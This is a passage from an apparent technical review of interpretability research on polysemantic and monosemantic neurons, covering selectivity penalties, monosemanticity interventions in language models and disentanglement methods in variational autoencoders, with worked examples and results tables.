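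Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition when only one feature is present at a time, since nothing interferes with it. Bricken and colleagues found this in practice when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at once. These models had no superposition, but their neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic.

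However, the example depends on having too few neurons. With four neurons, one for each feature, the model would predict every token perfectly and both losses would be zero. Cross-entropy therefore makes a shortage of neurons more harmful to monosemantic models, but the argument does not show that they would do worse with enough neurons.

### Neurons that mix features by accident

Having enough neurons does not guarantee that each feature gets its own. Victor Lecomte and colleagues call the result "incidental polysemanticity", which they describe in a research post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, and in a 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*

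The toy network has n features and at least as many neurons, and training includes a penalty on the neurons' total activity. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all of them at the same constant rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

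Two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, can have the same winning neuron. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron has to stop representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, a ReLU at the output can distinguish them, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. The features never occur together in the training data, so sharing the neuron doesn't raise the loss, and training doesn't end the sharing.

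Among n features, there are about n²/2 pairs. In a layer of m neurons, both features in a pair have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs are opposite half the time, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths agreed well with the formula. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

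Widening a layer is therefore a very inefficient way to remove this kind of mixing. But because the features share a neuron by chance, a change in training could separate them without making the final network much larger. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training a bit longer. They hope each copy will then keep one feature, but they present this as an untested idea.

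Their example is unusually favourable to sharing, because real features sometimes occur together, which gives training a reason to separate them. The workshop paper also finds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty on activity. Accidental mixing can also be harmful. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that the additional models researchers train to separate features have many polysemantic solutions, where training can get stuck at a higher loss than necessary.

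*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a mixed neuron without changing the network's output. It divides the neuron's incoming weights among several new units so that each unit responds mainly to one concept and their sum always equals the original neuron's input. Trained image models lost no accuracy when split this way. The split makes the neuron easier to interpret, but the network adds the units back together before the next step, so later layers still receive the mixed signal. The result therefore doesn't show that the network could do the same work if its features stayed separate.

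We therefore can't tell how much a trained network's performance depends on polysemantic neurons by counting them. Shi and colleagues make the related point that we can't tell whether a layer lacks room for its features just from its neurons' mixed responses. Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether most polysemanticity in real networks is necessary or accidental, and in their workshop paper they call for measuring how much performance a network would lose without it.

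## Penalties for and against selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested how much image classifiers depend on selective neurons by making neurons more or less selective during training and comparing the results. Earlier studies had mostly switched off neurons in trained networks, and their findings conflicted. Switching off a neuron shows how much a trained network relies on it, but not whether the network needed to learn such neurons at all. It can also mislead if several neurons do the same job, because removing one then changes little.

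### A reward or penalty with one setting

Class selectivity is the degree to which a neuron prefers one class of images, such as cats, to the others. Leavitt and Morcos used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They treated each filter's average response across the image as one neuron, then averaged again over all images of each class. From these averages they calculated the class selectivity index:

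SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average response to its preferred class, and μ_rest is its average response to all other classes. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

Because the index is differentiable, it can be part of the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean SI

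A positive α rewards selectivity during training, a negative α penalizes it, and α = 0 gives an ordinary network. Selectivity is averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over layers, so that layers with many neurons don't dominate. The output layer is exempt because a classifier's outputs have to be class-selective.

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained ResNet20 and a variant of VGG16 on CIFAR10, which has ten classes. They trained each network 20 times at each value of α, with different random seeds.

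### Lower selectivity was cheap and higher selectivity was not

Reducing selectivity did little harm, and on Tiny ImageNet it helped:

| Network | Mean index | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (α = −1) | 0.35 → 0.22 | 51.6% → 53.6% |
| ResNet18 (α = −3) | 0.35 → 0.12 | not significant |
| ResNet20 | 2.5 times lower | none |
| ResNet20 | about 20 times lower | about −2 points |
| VGG16 | 5 times lower | −0.5 points |
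| VGG16 | 0.35 → 0.03 | about −1 point |

A neuron with an index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the average of the others. At 0.22 it responds 1.6 times as strongly, so even the ordinary networks were far from having one neuron per class.

Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, the drop was significant at α = 0.1, the smallest value tested. At α = 2, accuracy was 6 points lower than at α = −2, and by α = 5 it had fallen to about 25%, less than half the original accuracy. ResNet20 had lost 5 points by α = 0.7. VGG16 declined more gradually, but its drop was also significant at α = 0.1.

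Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two side effects as explanations for the loss of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity left many neurons in ResNet20 permanently inactive, but accuracy still collapsed when a modified ReLU kept all of them active. Neurons could also have raised their selectivity index by staying inactive on nearly all images, but at α = 0.7 most neurons in ResNet20 still responded to over 80% of images.

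With strong rewards or penalties, the networks often took more than 1.5 times as many passes through the data to get close to their best accuracy, and the number of training passes was fixed. Part of the collapse at α = 5 could therefore come from slow learning rather than a lack of capacity. Slow learning is a less plausible explanation for the losses at small values of α.

The gain on Tiny ImageNet also has more than one possible explanation. The selectivity penalty may have helped by keeping the network from fitting its training images too closely, as many constraints do. The comparison was with a network without the penalty, not one with a different added constraint, so it doesn't rule this out.

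### Checking other directions

A network could satisfy a penalty on selective neurons by rotating its activity so that the selective directions no longer line up with neurons. As in the square code for two variables, such a rotation does not affect a linear readout. Leavitt and Morcos therefore checked whether the penalty had removed selectivity or only moved it to other directions.

They first compared networks with canonical correlation analysis, a method that ignores rotations and other reversible linear transformations. If the penalty had only rotated the activity, a penalized network and an ordinary one should have differed no more than two penalized networks with different random seeds. The penalized and ordinary networks differed significantly more than that at every setting except the weakest penalty on ResNet18.

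The second check was to search each layer for the rotation that gave the highest index. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had lost selectivity in general and not just along the neuron axes. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so the penalty may have done little more than rotate the representation there.

### A fur neuron is not class-selective

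These results would be bad news for interpretability if class selectivity were the same as monosemanticity. But a neuron that responds only to fur has one meaning and serves several classes. If a neuron responds equally to k of C classes and never to the rest, its index is (C − k)/(C + k − 2). For CIFAR10, this gives:

| Neuron responds to | Meanings | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 1.00 |
| Cats and trucks | 2 | 0.80 |
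| Fur (cats, deer, dogs and horses) | 1 | 0.50 |
| An edge equally common in all classes | 1 | 0.00 |

The polysemantic neuron that responds to cats and trucks has a higher index than the monosemantic neuron that responds to fur. With 200 classes, a neuron for two unrelated classes would have an index of 0.99. Rewarding a high index can therefore make neurons less monosemantic, and penalizing it doesn't necessarily make them polysemantic.

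The reward might be especially harmful in early layers. They detect simple local patterns such as edges, from which it is hard to tell a cat from a truck, and later layers need those patterns for many classes. Leavitt and Morcos also ran versions of the experiment that changed selectivity in only three layers:

| Change | First three layers | Last three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Less selective, ResNet18 | accuracy rose | rose by less than half a point at α = −0.2, no gain by α = −0.4 |
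| Less selective, ResNet20 | little or no effect | accuracy fell |
| More selective, both networks | accuracy fell at once | accuracy fell at once |

The first two rows suggest that class selectivity is more useful near the output, as one would expect. But rewarding selectivity in the last three layers also did harm, so the limits of early layers can't fully explain the results. Late layers may also need features that several classes share, such as wheels for cars and trucks. This experiment did not measure the cost of monosemanticity itself, which would require rewarding neurons for having a single meaning of whatever kind suits their layer.

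### Inhibiting monosemantic neurons

Other researchers have tried to change monosemanticity more directly, but they disagree about whether to increase or reduce it. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, propose that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, and that training should reduce the number further.

They started with an experiment on Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. When they switched off a neuron that responded to French, the loss on French text rose less in larger models. This fits their hypothesis, but it would also happen if larger models had several monosemantic neurons for French.

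To find monosemantic neurons during training without a list of features, Wang and colleagues use the "monosemantic scale":

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z is the neuron's activity on the current input, and z̄ and S² are its mean and variance on earlier inputs. The scale φ is high when a neuron is unusually active, which is not quite the same as having one meaning. If a neuron's activity is 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the others, then φ = (1 − p)/p when it is active, or 99 if p is 1%. The value is the same whether those 1% of inputs share one feature or are split among ten unrelated features that each occur in 0.1% of inputs. For a monosemantic neuron whose feature is present in half of all inputs, φ is only 1.

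During training, the method replaces the activity of the neuron with the highest φ with that neuron's mean, so later layers have to rely on other neurons. An extra step, "reverse deactivation", is meant to train earlier layers to activate the neuron less. Suppose the neuron's mean is 1 and its activity is 7. Later layers receive 1, and a higher value, say 2, would reduce the loss. If this correction reaches the earlier layers unchanged, they raise the true activity from 7 to 8. Reverse deactivation flips the sign of the correction, so the activity falls to 6.

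Wang and colleagues compared this with two simpler versions, one that blocks the correction and one that passes it on unchanged. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, and scored it on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. They also fine-tuned three sizes of Swin, an image classifier:

| Method | Reduction in φ per update (Swin-B) | BERT | Swin-T | Swin-S | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.003% | 79.6 | 80.9 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
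| Correction blocked | −0.017% | 79.6 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| Correction unchanged | −0.044% | 79.8 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| Correction reversed | 0.013% | 80.2 | 81.1 | 83.4 | 85.1 |

Reversing the correction gave the best or joint best score each time, and tuning the method's settings raised BERT to 80.5 and Swin-B to 85.2. The paper reports that these improvements are statistically significant. But the improvements don't closely follow the changes in φ. On Swin-S, the two simpler versions did just as well, even though both increased φ in the measurements on Swin-B. The reductions in φ are also tiny, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the small steps of fine-tuning.

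They expected larger gains from using the method earlier, during pretraining. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) tests this on Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. It adds a penalty to the loss for the 2% of neurons with the highest monosemantic scale in two middle layers. The penalty is the logarithm of φ, which turns the division by S² into the subtraction of a constant, so only the squared deviation from the mean matters. The baselines include dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

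Average scores improved by about 2%, but the models received only a tenth of the usual training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four possible answers, they scored 25% or less, which is no better than guessing. On the easier version of the test, the penalized models did worse in most settings. These results are therefore weak evidence about fully trained models.

### Encouraging monosemantic neurons

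Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute both the hypothesis and the remedy. They point out that larger models are not consistently less monosemantic. By a measure based on each neuron's weights and bias, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. The two largest GPT-2 models are more monosemantic than the medium one.

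Yan and colleagues instead measured changes within a single model during direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. In GPT-2 models, DPO increased the weight-based measure in early layers and decreased it in later ones. For Llama models, which have no biases, they used "feature decorrelation", which is one minus the cosine similarity between the activity patterns for different inputs. DPO also increased decorrelation, so they added a penalty on correlated patterns to encourage it further.

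Decorrelation is an even more doubtful measure of monosemanticity than φ. Rotating all activity patterns together can mix features in every neuron, but it does not change the angles between the patterns, so their decorrelation stays the same. Yan and colleagues do offer some evidence about the neurons themselves. With the penalty, activity in the deeper layers varied more from neuron to neuron, which they interpret as greater activation sparsity.

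They tested whether fine-tuned models avoided toxic text, reframed negative thoughts and resisted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with GPT-3.5 as the judge. They also tried an L1 penalty, which reduces total activity and so encourages sparsity along the neuron axes. Averaged over the three tests, the percentages of acceptable answers were:

| Model | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DPO with decorrelation penalty |
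|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6 | 37.0 | 43.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 55.8 | 52.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.2 | 50.9 | 53.0 |

The decorrelation penalty added 7.5 points on average, much more than any of the gains from inhibition. But the L1 penalty, which should affect individual neurons more directly, added only 0.6 points and made one model worse. This suggests that decorrelation helped for some reason other than monosemanticity.

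Yan and colleagues give such a reason themselves. DPO can overfit when it has few examples, because it keeps increasing the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and more varied activity patterns counteract this. DPO was also a weak baseline in places. On sycophancy, Llama 2 7B scored 11.1% after DPO and 20% after ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Most of the sycophancy scores are multiples of 2.2 points, which suggests a test of about 45 questions, where a few answers can change the score a lot.

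The opposite recommendations come from studies that changed and measured different things. Wang and colleagues made unusually active neurons less active and measured general language and image skills, while Yan and colleagues made activity patterns less alike and measured compliance with human preferences. Both methods could help simply by preventing a model from relying too heavily on a few patterns in its training data. Neither study counted how many features the neurons responded to before and after training.

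### An advantage when labels are wrong

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue more specifically that monosemantic neurons help when data are noisy or scarce. They trained image networks by contrastive learning, which makes a network represent two altered versions of one image similarly and different images differently. The loss depends only on inner products between representations, so rotating them all together leaves it unchanged, and ordinary training does not push features to line up with neurons.

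Adding a ReLU to the output removes most of this freedom because activity can no longer be negative. Each output neuron then responds almost entirely to images of one class. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second model that separates features after training. They then trained linear classifiers on each type of representation, with some of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was:

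| Dataset | Wrong labels in training | Ordinary | With ReLU | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 54.5 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 35.7 | 44.9 | 39.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0% | 66.8 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 50% | 56.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 34.4 | 48.1 | 45.9 |

With correct labels, the monosemantic representations were slightly worse. They did better on both datasets once 10% of the labels were wrong, and their advantage was largest at 90%. Learning is still possible at 90% because the correct label appears on 10% of the images in a class, and each wrong label on only about 0.9%.

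Zhang and colleagues measure monosemanticity by how many of the images that activate a neuron belong to the most common class among them, which is another form of class selectivity. Yet their ReLU lowered accuracy on clean data by at most 1.7 points, while rewarding selectivity considerably harmed Leavitt and Morcos's classifiers. One likely reason is that the ReLU only affects the final representation, where the network can line up its features with neurons without losing much accuracy. The ReLU also doesn't reward the network for trading accuracy for a higher selectivity score.

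The same constraint helped when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a whole network on few images. With 10% of the training data, accuracy rose by 3.9 points on new images but fell on the training images, a sign of less overfitting. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to classify the sentiment of film reviews, adding ReLUs to the small set of extra weights they trained. Accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 92.8% for the usual method, and an automated measure of harmful answers was 3.5, compared with 7.9. On a second dataset, the harm score hardly changed (6.12 and 6.04). For the language model, they measured only how often the added activity was zero, so this experiment is about sparsity rather than monosemanticity.

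They also trained a toy network with 40 features and 20 dimensions. With clean data, the version with superposition classified inputs better because it had the capacity to keep more features. The version without superposition was more robust, doing better when 90% of the labels were wrong or when the inputs were noisy.

The paper's mathematical explanation for this is less convincing than the experiment. It compares a monosemantic neuron, x₁, with a polysemantic one, x₁ − x₂, on the task of deciding which feature is larger. It scores each neuron by the distance between the averages of the two classes, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Without noise, the polysemantic neuron scores higher, at 10.2 to 6.2. With 25% wrong labels, the monosemantic neuron scores slightly higher, at 2.11 to 2.09.

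But this criterion depends on the units of activity. Halving the polysemantic neuron's activity would double its score to 4.19, although a linear classifier could undo the change by doubling a weight. Squaring the distance removes this dependence, and the polysemantic neuron then still scores higher when 25% of the labels are wrong, at 0.78 to 0.43. The advantage of monosemantic features under noise therefore probably comes from how classifiers learn from a limited number of examples, which this calculation leaves out.

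## Disentanglement penalties in generative models

Researchers rarely have a list of the features a classifier or language model ought to represent, but they often have one for generative models, which learn to produce data such as images, because they draw the training images with a computer program. For example, dSprites is a set of black-and-white images that vary in five factors: shape (heart, oval or square), size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. After training, researchers can check whether each unit of the model follows a single factor.

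In this field, researchers usually call a representation disentangled only if each unit responds to one factor. This is stricter than the definition used so far, which only requires each factor to have its own direction. Researchers therefore aim for a code that is both disentangled and monosemantic, and they usually add a penalty during training to get it.

### A price on information

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each image into a few numbers, called latent variables or latents, and rebuilds the image from them. One network, the encoder, turns the image into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent. The model then samples each latent from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the image from these samples. To generate a new image, the model samples all latents from a standard normal distribution and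 runs only the decoder.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a cost for each latent:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This penalty is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but then the latent carries no information about the image. To make images distinguishable, the encoder has to spread out the means or reduce the noise, and both increase the penalty.

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the penalty on information in the latent code by an adjustable number β. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a higher β gives this penalty more weight relative to reconstruction error.

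The reason this favours independent latents becomes clear when one splits the cost into parts, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, did. Averaged over all images, the cost is the sum of:

- the information that the latents carry about the image
- the total correlation, which measures how strongly the latents depend on each other
- the mismatch between each latent's overall distribution and a standard normal one.

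Total correlation is zero for independent latents and 0.74 bits for two normally distributed latents with a correlation of 0.8. A higher β therefore discourages overlapping latents, but it discourages latents from carrying information just as strongly.

### Components that cost more than they are worth

A model with a linear encoder and decoder shows how much information is lost. Suppose the data have three independent, normally distributed components with variances 5, 2 and 0.8, and the decoder assumes noise with variance s² = 0.5 in each component. The reconstruction error in the loss is then (x − x̂)²/(2s²), where x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

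Dividing the whole loss by β does not change which model minimises it. The error term becomes (x − x̂)²/(2βs²), and the penalty on the latents returns to its ordinary weight. A linear β-VAE therefore behaves like an ordinary VAE that assumes noise with a variance of βs².

A component survives only if its variance λ exceeds βs². The best model then uses ½ log₂(λ/(βs²)) bits for it and leaves an average squared error of βs². It ignores all other components, so their error is their full variance:

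| β | Variance needed to survive | Bits for the component with variance 5 | Variance 2 | Variance 0.8 | Components kept | Total squared error, of 7.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.3 |

The penalty removes the weakest components and makes the surviving ones less precise. It ranks components only by variance, so it drops a small detail before a large one even if the small one matters more to the model's users.

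The latents are already independent at β = 1, where the model keeps all three components, so independence did not require losing any of this information.

### Cleaner latents and blurrier images

Higgins and colleagues tested the method on all 737,280 combinations of the five factors in dSprites, using models with ten latents. To score disentanglement, they chose one factor and generated pairs of images that shared its value but differed in the others. A linear classifier then predicted the shared factor from the average differences between the latents of each pair. This is easy if each factor has its own latent, because the shared factor's latent hardly differs between the two images.

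The β-VAE scored 99.2% with β = 4, while the ordinary VAE scored 61.6%. The ordinary VAE was a rather weak baseline, since principal component analysis, a simple linear method, scored 84.9%.

Reconstructions worsened in the way the linear example suggests. Higgins and colleagues report that a higher β can make images blurrier and lose some factors, particularly those that change only a few pixels. Raising β also improves disentanglement only up to a point. Once the latents can no longer carry all the factors, the model compresses several together, and the latents become mixed again. They say it is often possible to find a model and a value of β that give both good reconstructions and well-separated latents.

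*Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. It cites earlier studies in which disentangled representations were easier to interpret but did worse on downstream tasks, and attributes the worse performance to the constraint that disentanglement puts on learning. It adds that hardly anyone has examined the trade-off in recommendation systems.

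Several methods try to keep the latents independent while losing less information. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) proposes raising the capacity of the latents gradually during training, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE increases the weight on total correlation only, and FactorVAE penalizes the same quantity but estimates it differently. In the linear example, a penalty on total correlation would lose no information at any strength, because the best ordinary VAE already has zero total correlation.

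### Independent latents need not match the factors

However, independent latents aren't necessarily monosemantic. Rotating two independent, standard normal factors by 45 degrees produces two latents that each mix both factors but are still independent and standard normal, and the decoder can undo the rotation.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this problem is general. For any set of two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, infinitely many transformations produce variables that have the same distribution but each depend on every factor. A method trained only on images therefore cannot identify the true factors unless the model and the data happen to favour the right solution or someone supplies labels.

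In the linear example, the different variances provide such a preference, because the VAE aligns its latents with components of unequal variance. If two components had the same variance, rotating their latents would not change the loss.

The theorem leaves open how often the available methods succeed in practice. Locatello and colleagues therefore compared six of them, including β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, on seven sets of images. They used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each, which makes 12,600 models, all with ten latents. They then asked how well one could predict a model's disentanglement scores:

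| What one knows about the model | Share of variance in scores explained |
|---|---|
| The method | 37% |
| The method and the penalty strength | 59% |

The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a bad setting and a good seed often beat one with a good setting and a bad seed, and no method was consistently the best. Measures that don't need labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models. Settings that had worked on one set of images were only a little better on another set than settings chosen at random. They did at least as well in 59% of trials with the same disentanglement score, and in 55% with a different one.

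A stronger penalty on total correlation generally made the randomly drawn latents less dependent on each other, as intended. But for most methods, it unexpectedly made the latents' means, which researchers normally use as the representation, more dependent. The one clear exception was a method that directly penalizes correlations between the means.

Such differences can also be hidden in networks other than generative models with random latents. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that each produce one fixed image. Networks evolved through an open-ended process and networks trained conventionally produced identical outputs, but their internal organisation differed greatly. As in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, task performance was a poor indicator of how well a network separated its features.

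### Learning later tasks from fewer examples

If a disentangled code is worth some loss of detail, it should make later tasks easier to learn. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to recover the factors from the latents. For each model, they divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled models did not reliably have higher ratios. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled, and that results might differ for models trained with labels.

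Reading off one factor at a time is also a very simple task. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Locatello, Schmidhuber and colleagues used a harder one, based on Raven's intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. In every row, one to three factors, such as colour and size, stay constant, and the solver has to choose which of six candidate images completes the pattern.

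The team trained 360 encoders with several disentanglement methods on two sets of images. They then trained 3,600 networks, ten per encoder, to solve puzzles from the encoder's latents. Guessing would give 17% accuracy, but the networks averaged about 80% on puzzles made from dSprites and 90% on those made from 3D Shapes, a set of images of simple coloured objects in a room.

Disentanglement strongly predicted accuracy during the first 20,000 training steps. By 100,000 steps, this correlation had mostly disappeared, and the encoder's reconstruction error predicted accuracy much better. That pattern fits the trade-off in β, because well-separated latents let a network learn faster, but more training cannot recover information the encoder has discarded. Among the best half of the models, though, a lower reconstruction error helped little, presumably because their latents already contained what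 the puzzles required.

"Few examples" is relative here, since 20,000 training steps with 32 new puzzles each amount to 640,000 puzzles. The scores that best predicted accuracy mostly measured whether each latent depends on only one factor, which is close to monosemanticity. Scores for whether each factor is encoded in only one latent were less predictive.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on one of the image sets, with encoders that learned from pairs of related images. Again, the benefit appeared only when there were few examples. In the networks described earlier, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that monosemantic representations helped most when labels were unreliable or scarce.

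A newer method seems to do better on the measure that Locatello and colleagues used. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports that its model kept 89.0% of its accuracy on 3D Shapes when the number of labels fell from 10,000 to 100, compared with 86.3% for the closest competing method. But the competing methods were also disentanglement methods, so the comparison doesn't show what disentanglement contributes. The ratio can also be high because the accuracy with many labels is low.

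Separation may have uses other than faster learning. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) examines attempts to remove knowledge of biology from a model without damaging the rest. It compares a series of models in which an increasing share of training steps used a method that keeps biology separate. As that share rose, biology became more separate from other subjects by all three measures, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. The study concludes that removing biology did more damage to other knowledge in the models where the subjects stayed mixed.

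### Combinations that the model has never seen

A model that represents shape and position separately should handle a familiar shape in a new place. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* by leaving combinations out of the training images and then having models reconstruct them.

An easy test on dSprites divided each of the five factors into three ranges, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and left one out of training: ovals below a certain size, in one corner, at certain rotations. A harder test left out every square in the right half of the image, a sixth of all images, but the training data still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

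They trained an ordinary VAE, two β-VAEs (β = 8 and 12) and three FactorVAEs, and reported the most disentangled of three runs for each. All the models passed the easy test and failed the harder one, regardless of how disentangled they were. On the harder test, less disentangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Models with a lower β generally reconstructed images better, in training and in the tests.

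Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder on the true factors instead of an encoder's latents, so its input was perfectly disentangled. This decoder could not draw a square on the right either. Results on 3D Shapes were similar.

The decoder might have been the only weak part. If the encoders had correctly represented a square on the right, their latents would still be useful for other tasks. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the encoders separately in *Lost in Latent Space*. They gave the models more guidance through a task that required combining two images, such as the shape from one and the position from the other. The resulting latents matched the factors closely, with typical alignment scores above 0.95 out of 1.

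The encoders nevertheless misplaced the unseen combinations, shifting their latents towards those of combinations from the training images. The reconstructions showed, for instance, an oval instead of a square, though in the correct position. The same happened with objects of a certain shape and colour in 3D Shapes and, less severely, in MPI3D, which includes photographs of real objects.

The monkeys in the study by Bernardi and colleagues had already seen the conditions that were new to the readout, but these models had never seen the missing combinations. A readout can use a disentangled code to generalize to new conditions only if the encoder represents those conditions in positions that fit the code's geometry.

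Tests in which models classify combinations of attributes instead of generating images of them have given mixed results. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), classifiers that used disentangled latents did no better than guessing on new combinations of shape and size in dSprites and MPI3D. On 3D Shapes, some reached a chance-corrected accuracy of nearly 30%. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites some studies that found no relation between disentanglement and generalization, and others in which disentanglement helped in specific settings.

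One such setting is recognising new combinations of attribute and object in photographs. *FlowComposer* (2026) describes a system with separate branches for attributes and objects, and a component that removes information about one from the other. Taking this component out clearly lowered accuracy on all the image sets. On some sets, however, the component could remove too much information, making a branch worse even at its own task. Each branch also still predicted the other's label much better than chance, so the separation was far from complete. The system therefore benefited from partial separation, but a monosemantic code requires stronger separation than this.

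### Single-factor neurons from an energy budget

The penalties so far act on information or on the dependence between latents. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) shows that two simpler constraints, both based on the brain, can also produce neurons that each represent a single factor. The first requires activity to be nonnegative, and the second penalizes the network's total energy, measured as average squared activity.

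Suppose two factors, e₁ and e₂, vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that represents e₁ linearly needs a constant added to its activity to keep it from going below zero. This constant uses energy but carries no information. A neuron that mixes both factors needs a larger constant, because independent factors sometimes reach their extremes together.

The proof requires the factors to be independent, with equal variance and the same limits on either side of zero. The neurons must also be linear functions of the factors. If the factors have variance σ² and range from −a to a, and M_jk is the weight of factor k in neuron j, the lowest possible energy is

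(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |M_jk||M_jl|

where C is the total variance of the neurons and the sum covers all neurons and all pairs of different factors k and l. For a given C, the energy is lowest when the sum is zero, which means that no neuron responds to more than one factor.

The condition that neurons be linear was missing from the original version of a second theorem, where the network must reconstruct its data exactly with readout weights of a fixed total size. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, and the corrected version of October 2026 includes a counterexample in which mixed, nonlinear neurons use half the energy of the best linear ones. The counterexample splits each signal between two neurons, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, so no constant is needed. One can do the same without mixing:

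| Code | Factors per neuron | Neurons | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (e₁ + 1)/√2 and (e₂ + 1)/√2 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| (e₁ + e₂)/2 + 1 and (e₁ − e₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| ReLU(e₁), ReLU(−e₁), ReLU(e₂), ReLU(−e₂) | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| The four neurons above after rotating the factors by 45° | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |

A linear readout recovers both factors exactly from each of these codes, with squared weights that sum to 4. Monosemantic neurons have much lower energy in the linear case, but the last two codes have equal energy. Whittington and colleagues prove that no other non-negative code does better than 0.67 under these conditions.

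These theorems require exact reconstruction, so their energy penalty, unlike a high β, doesn't remove any information. It only selects among equally informative codes. The network does need at least one neuron for each factor it has to read out, but not for every factor that could exist.

In simulations, whether factors vary independently affects how well networks separate them. Whittington and colleagues trained networks to predict both their own location and the location of objects. When objects could appear anywhere, networks with a ReLU developed separate groups of neurons for space and for objects, while networks without one developed a single mixed group. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the neurons for space shifted their activity towards the objects. Features of real text or images are often correlated, so a constraint like the ReLU might leave some of them mixed.

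For nonlinear tasks and networks, the evidence comes from experiments rather than a theorem. In these experiments, neurons in the early layers respond to mixtures of factors, and the mixing gradually decreases toward the output, or toward the latents in an autoencoder. A network that receives pixels has to combine many of them nonlinearly before any neuron can represent shape or position alone. The experiments therefore support looking for monosemantic neurons in later layers, but they give no reason to expect the same constraints to make every layer monosemantic.

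## Activation functions and expert routing that favour monosemantic neurons

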